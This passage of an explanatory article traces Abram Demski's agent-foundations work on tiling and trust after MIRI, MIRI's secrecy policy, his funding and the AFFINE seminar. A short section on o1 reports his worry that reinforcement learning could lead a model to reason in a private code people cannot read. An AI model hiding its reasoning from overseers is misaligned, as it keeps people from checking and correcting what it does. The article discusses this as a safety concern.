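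But UDT has to be given the right initial beliefs for each problem, while evidential decision theory needs only the agent's current ones. Demski called this a real drawback, and expected it to be even greater where humans and AI use different concepts. He also asked which mathematical truths the initial beliefs should include. So fourteen months after he thought he was close to a solution, it was still unclear what beliefs a reasoner with limited time should start with.

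In his research description for MATS, the training programme, Demski responds to this by changing the question. In what appears to be an earlier version of the page, he started with an agent trusting itself, and asked applicants to know UDT more than logical induction. In the later version, he starts with people trusting AI and models each side as a logical inductor that just acts on its current beliefs, so neither depends on an arbitrary first guess. Demski thinks this is a little closer to what happens at the leading AI companies. This approach is less general, because agents of this kind would still want to rewrite themselves before meeting Omega.

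In the Manifund proposal, Demski gave a 75% probability to spending at least 60% of the coming year on tiling, and also 75% to spending at least 30% on applying his understanding of tiling to large language models. His publications don't show how he divided his time in 2025, but they fit the tiling forecast reasonably well, since they include a second paper on trust and a review of a theory he wanted to use. The language-model forecast looks less well supported, because he wrote up his main machine-learning ideas only in January 2026.

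### The side line on language models

The proposal's example of this nearer-term work was *o1 is a bad idea* (2024), about a model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. Demski argued that when users asked GPT-4 to reason step by step, the text it produced was in some weak sense how it reached its answer. OpenAI trained o1 by reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever leads to better answers, and that may be better reasoning in English or a private code that people cannot read. He also worried that more reinforcement learning makes it more important to specify human values exactly. A commenter replied that models that reason out loud might be safer than the alternatives, if developers can keep the written reasoning faithful to the real process.

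In Demski's account, MIRI's agent foundations programme aimed to formalise concepts such as human values, because only formal systems allow strong guarantees. Doing this completely would come close to finishing philosophy. Demski also concedes that language models had meanwhile picked up many informal human concepts without anyone formalising them. If you ask GPT-4 for a plan to eliminate cancer, for example, it does not suggest killing everything that could get cancer. Demski thought this informal understanding was worth preserving but unreliable when a powerful system optimises hard for a goal, because the machine's versions of human concepts break down under that much optimisation.

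He has since described another way to make the theory useful sooner, which the earlier MATS page calls "guessing ahead". Before the theory is finished, he tries to guess what advice for engineers it would lead to, and looks for experiments on current kinds of AI that would follow from that advice. He considers this more speculative than the main research.

### Can AI speed up the theory?

How much AI can speed up this research depends on what is slowing it down, and much of the difficulty in tiling is finding the right statement to prove. When a commenter on *Seeking Collaborators* asked whether philosophical or mathematical skill was the bottleneck, Demski answered that he had set out several concrete subgoals that people could approach as mathematics. New tiling theorems need new ideas, though, and he thought those required philosophical skill. AI could probably help a great deal with weakening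 an assumption in an existing proof, but it is less clear how much it would help with deciding what should count as an observation for an agent that is only thinking. A computer can check that a proof is valid, but it can't check whether the proof's assumptions describe any AI system that someone might build.

*What Comes with Cheap Math* (2026) gives a first-hand account of this kind of work. It has the same goal as Demski's later MATS project, and its writer developed the theory with Anthropic's Claude 4.8. The writer was not confident that this was faster than the old way, because it shifted attention from the mathematics to the intuitions behind it. Still, the writer thought the model had passed "some sort of tipping point" and felt able to keep making progress in a new way. One person's impression is weak evidence, but it suggests that AI is already taking over part of the work while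 people still judge which ideas are worth pursuing.

The theorems in *Understanding Trust* came twelve years after the first draft on tiling agents. At that pace, another advance of the same size would come in about 2037, five years after the median date for AGI in MIRI's 2023 poll of its researchers. If the poll's median is roughly right, the theory probably won't matter for the first AGI systems unless many more people join the work or AI does much of it. In the second case, researchers would have to rely on AI to help them work out when to trust it.

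## Paying for the research and doing it in public

Demski had worked full-time on MIRI's agent foundations team since 2017, and MIRI had kept most of its new results private since 2018. After the team closed, he had to find his own funding and could decide how much to publish. Funding and publishing are linked because independent researchers usually have to show donors some of their work, while an institute with reserves can support researchers for years without showing outsiders what they have found.

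### Why MIRI stopped publishing by default

Nate Soares (2018) announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that most of MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless someone decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

One reason was that a theory of how to align AI might also help people build it. Soares used two pieces of mathematics to explain why this is hard to predict. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, which shows how large the rounding errors could be. It makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster, and Soares thought MIRI should spread alignment theory as widely as possible if it turned out to be similar. Probability theory can't identify photographs of cats by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning,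 so publishing alignment theory that resembled it might bring dangerous AI closer. It can take years to find out where an insight leads, so Soares favoured caution and possibly very long delays in publishing.

He also thought secrecy would speed up the research. Some of MIRI's researchers shied away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet checked, and Soares suspected that most of the deep insights might lie there. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. Explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders also took time and did them little good. Soares compared MIRI's work to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could skip while they waited for James Clerk Maxwell to turn Faraday's intuitions into a few equations.

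Soares expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, get less outside scientific feedback, and give donors less evidence that its work was worth supporting. On balance, he still expected the research to go significantly faster.

Soares conceded that publishing would be less dangerous if AGI was close, because alignment theory would have little time to influence how people built it. But he wanted a policy that would also be safe if AGI was a long way off. By 2024, MIRI thought it more plausible that existing algorithms were nearly enough to build AGI. By Soares's reasoning, that weakened the case for keeping theory secret, although it did not affect his claim that researchers think better behind closed doors.

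### Demski's case for public research

In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski wrote that his time at MIRI had left him somewhat burned out on highly secretive work, and that he found it hard to see how such work could do any good. The idea at MIRI had always been that if the researchers came up with something good enough, "something would happen", but it was never clear to him what. Soares did offer an answer in 2018, saying that MIRI would wait until its ideas were much clearer and then pass them on, or share them earlier if a trustworthy project asked for them. But that left open who would run such a project and whether the ideas would be ready before it needed them.

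Demski also argued that secret research gets less feedback, which he thought slowed it significantly, though he acknowledged that some people at MIRI disagreed. He still thought some work should stay private or even highly secret, roughly the work on dangerous AI capabilities, but added that the line between capabilities and safety is not clean. He wrote that the case for public work was "also fraught", and that how open he could be might depend on his next employer.

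MIRI's record doesn't show whether secrecy speeds up research. In 2018 Soares declined to publish the details of its engineering-heavy projects, and two years later he judged that they had largely failed. They might have failed in public too, but outsiders can't examine them to find out. Soares also mentioned in 2018 that he had "stumbled across a solution" to the original version of the tiling problem, Demski's subject, and that a paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually". Demski did not mention this solution in either of his long descriptions of the problem in late 2024, though he did write in *Seeking Collaborators* that the field had many unpublished results and ideas. Anyone joining the work that year would have had to learn these from him, since he knew of nobody else still working on it.

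### The Patreon

Demski didn't expect Patreon to become his main source of income, but he thought that would be a pretty good outcome. He would much rather be funded by many people who thought his work was important than have to justify it regularly in grant applications.

Readers of *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* mostly told Demski to ask for more. One pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters at his highest tier to make a salary. Another proposed a $10,000-a-month tier, because "Nobody will press the button that isn't there". When a $500 tier appeared, someone promptly took it, and the same reader asked for a higher one. One supporter, who had chosen the $50 tier partly because it was then the highest, suspected that the $500 supporter had done the same, and suggested adding a new top tier whenever anyone bought the existing one. Demski was also advised to hide the small tiers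 so that visitors would first see $50, $200 and $500.

By December 2024, the Patreon was bringing in about $2,000 a month. About a quarter of that came from the $500-a-month supporter, if they were still subscribed.

MIRI, too, dislikes justifying each piece of work to donors. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a reader complained that withholding research was a poor way to raise money from the public, and asked for a list of outputs and costs. Duncan Sabien replied that secrecy was not the reason MIRI published no complete list. MIRI wanted donors who would let it try unusual projects without exhaustively justifying each one, and Sabien thought donors who preferred to buy a specific, known product should give it less. Demski wanted the same freedom, but he no longer had an institute's reserves to draw on.

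### Grants and a private donor

In a proposal he later posted on Manifund, Demski said he thought he could earn at least $100 an hour elsewhere but asked for $60, which comes to $124,800 for a year of full-time work. Health insurance for himself and one dependent, at about $800 a month each, added $19,200. The total was $144,000, or $12,000 a month, six times what the Patreon was bringing in. He would have needed 240 supporters giving $50 a month to raise that much.

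Demski thought he could manage on $100,000 with some compromises. Above $180,000, he did not expect extra money to make him much more productive in a given year, and would treat it as funding for a longer period. He might have paid for an office, since his workspace took up half of his bedroom.

Demski had applied to two funds in the middle of 2024, around the time he lost his job. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) asks independent assessors to recommend grants, which philanthropists fund. It gave him a $10,000 speculation grant but eventually declined his application. The Long-Term Future Fund had not given him a definite answer when he wrote the proposal.

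Demski drafted the proposal to raise money for 2025 and intended to post it in December 2024, but he found a private donor first and put it aside. Transferring the money was "a bit of a slog". He and the donor spent about six months on taxes and similar questions, and paid some lawyers, before deciding to use Manifund after all. A reader of his original post had suggested Manifund the previous August because it would let American taxpayers deduct their donations. Demski then posted the proposal with a goal of $100,000, the amount he expected from the donor.

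Fiscal sponsors handle this kind of paperwork, so Demski lost time as well as money when MIRI decided not to sponsor the team. His experience gives limited support to the idea that donations from many readers can replace a salary. If the Patreon kept its level, it and the donor together would bring in about $124,000 a year, more than the amount he thought he could live on. But about four-fifths of that would come from the one donor, who could stop giving.

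In January 2026, Demski reported that grants and donations had covered his work for 2025 and 2026, and that his savings would last beyond that. He reopened the Manifund project to raise money for 2027.

Demski's public record probably helped him make his case. In the Manifund proposal, he cited 217 LessWrong posts and 19 academic-style papers, 12 of them peer-reviewed. He wrote that people working on AI safety had often read some of his posts. If MIRI had kept all of his work private, he would have had much less to show people who didn't know him.

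### What Demski did in the open

In the original post, Demski said he hoped to write more for the public and to hold more of his research video calls as open discussions. His first opportunity was AI Safety Camp, a part-time volunteer programme that ran from January to April 2025, where he was an unpaid mentor to Norman Hsia, Hanna Gabor, Paul Rapoport and Roman Malov. A few others came to the weekly meetings, which continued after the programme ended and stayed open to anyone who asked.

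The mentees helped him improve *Understanding Trust*, which is modest evidence for his claim about feedback. He had drafted the paper in 2024, before the camp began, but MIRI's policy would have made it harder for outsiders even to improve an existing draft.

Explaining the work took more effort than Demski had planned for, as Soares had warned in 2018. Demski recorded most of the meetings and meant to publish them, but he found that he disliked listening to himself talk, and he struggled to edit the recordings or even review other people's edits. By January 2026, he had posted two, with minimal editing by AI, and promised more very soon.

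He was more successful with writing. In November 2025, he attended Inkhaven, a writing residency, where he published a post every day, and found it exhausting. He covered many topics he had long meant to write about, including Eisenstat's theory of concepts, though perhaps in rougher form than usual. MATS did not take him as a mentor for 2025, but he was to mentor there in summer 2026.

### The search for a shared home

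The Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) was one attempt to give the former team its own institution. It applied to SFF on behalf of several former MIRI members but received relatively little, and someone involved said the researchers would probably have to keep applying for money separately.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $244,000 for AFFINE in 2025: $79,000 for algorithm design and $165,000 for technical research. At the rate Demski had asked for, that would pay one researcher for about twenty months. In 2026 the fund recommended $203,000, about 0.3% of the $63.64 million it expected to distribute in its main round.

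Sam Eisenstat had much more success getting funding on his own. Before joining MIRI, he worked on the automatic construction of deep-learning models at Google, according to his MIRI staff profile, *Sam Eisenstat*. In 2024, the year it turned Demski down, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $103,000 for what is evidently Eisenstat's research, followed by $593,000 in 2025 and $500,000 in 2026. So its assessors were willing to fund agent foundations, at least when they liked the programme.

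MIRI is the receiving charity for the whole 2026 grant and was also to receive half of the 2025 money. This looks a lot like the fiscal sponsorship that MIRI decided against for the team as a whole. Bensinger had attributed that decision to the leaders' lack of hope in agent foundations, but MIRI apparently had no objection in principle to handling money for such research.

The source of the money had changed too. Open Philanthropy had for years been the biggest funder of AI safety, but a critic argued on LessWrong that it would no longer support Demski, Garrabrant or most of the others who had shaped the field. The critic thought it was afraid of embarrassing its main backer, Dustin Moskovitz. Another reader thought it didn't fund much technical research of any kind. However, Moskovitz was the source of $435,000 of Eisenstat's 2026 grant and $166,000 of AFFINE's, both through SFF.

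AFFINE's most visible project has been training newcomers. Its *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) asked for $179,520 to hold a month-long seminar at a chateau in the Czech countryside, and up to $1.6 million for a year-long fellowship afterwards for about ten of the participants. A private funder paid for the seminar in February, but the organisers were still looking for money for the fellowship.

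Demski was enthusiastic and offered to be involved. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who had researched alignment at MIRI for about seven years, guessed that the problem was too hard for humans to solve soon, much as MIRI's leaders believe. Benson-Tilsen still recommended giving AFFINE at least $240,000, enough for the seminar and a minimal fellowship. Learning to approach the problem probably takes several years, and without longer support, much of what people learned in a month might be wasted.

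Johannes Mayer, who had tried to teach alignment research, doubted that the organisers knew how to do it. When a problem had no obvious next step, his students tended to escape into linear algebra or other people's papers, where the next step was clear. Mateusz Bagiński, who created AFFINE, answered that the organisers knew about this danger, but that newcomers first needed to learn which approaches fail and why. He did not expect most newcomers to acquire the research skills Mayer had in mind.

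The seminar ran from 28 April to 28 May 2026 with thirty participants, and Demski was one of the mentors. So many people applied that Bagiński and Roberts, in *Applications open for the Online wing of the AFFINE Superintelligence Alignment Seminar*, invited others to join remotely. The organisers told participants that nobody would judge them on their output, but at first they did not believe it. Halfway through, the organisers paused the seminar to tell them that they were focusing far too much on producing something to show.

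A month later, participants gave an average rating of 9.1 out of 10 for their willingness to recommend the seminar and 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of the alignment problem. These scores show that people valued the seminar, but not whether any of them will do good research. The organisers warned against giving the scores much weight. They were more surprised that participants who worked on governance said they had got much more out of the seminar than out of events designed for people in governance.

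AFFINE scheduled a second seminar for January 2027 and hopes to eventually build a hub that can create and support several research organisations. To prepare, Bagiński and two colleagues asked donors to pay them the minimum wage for two months. AFFINE received $10,000.
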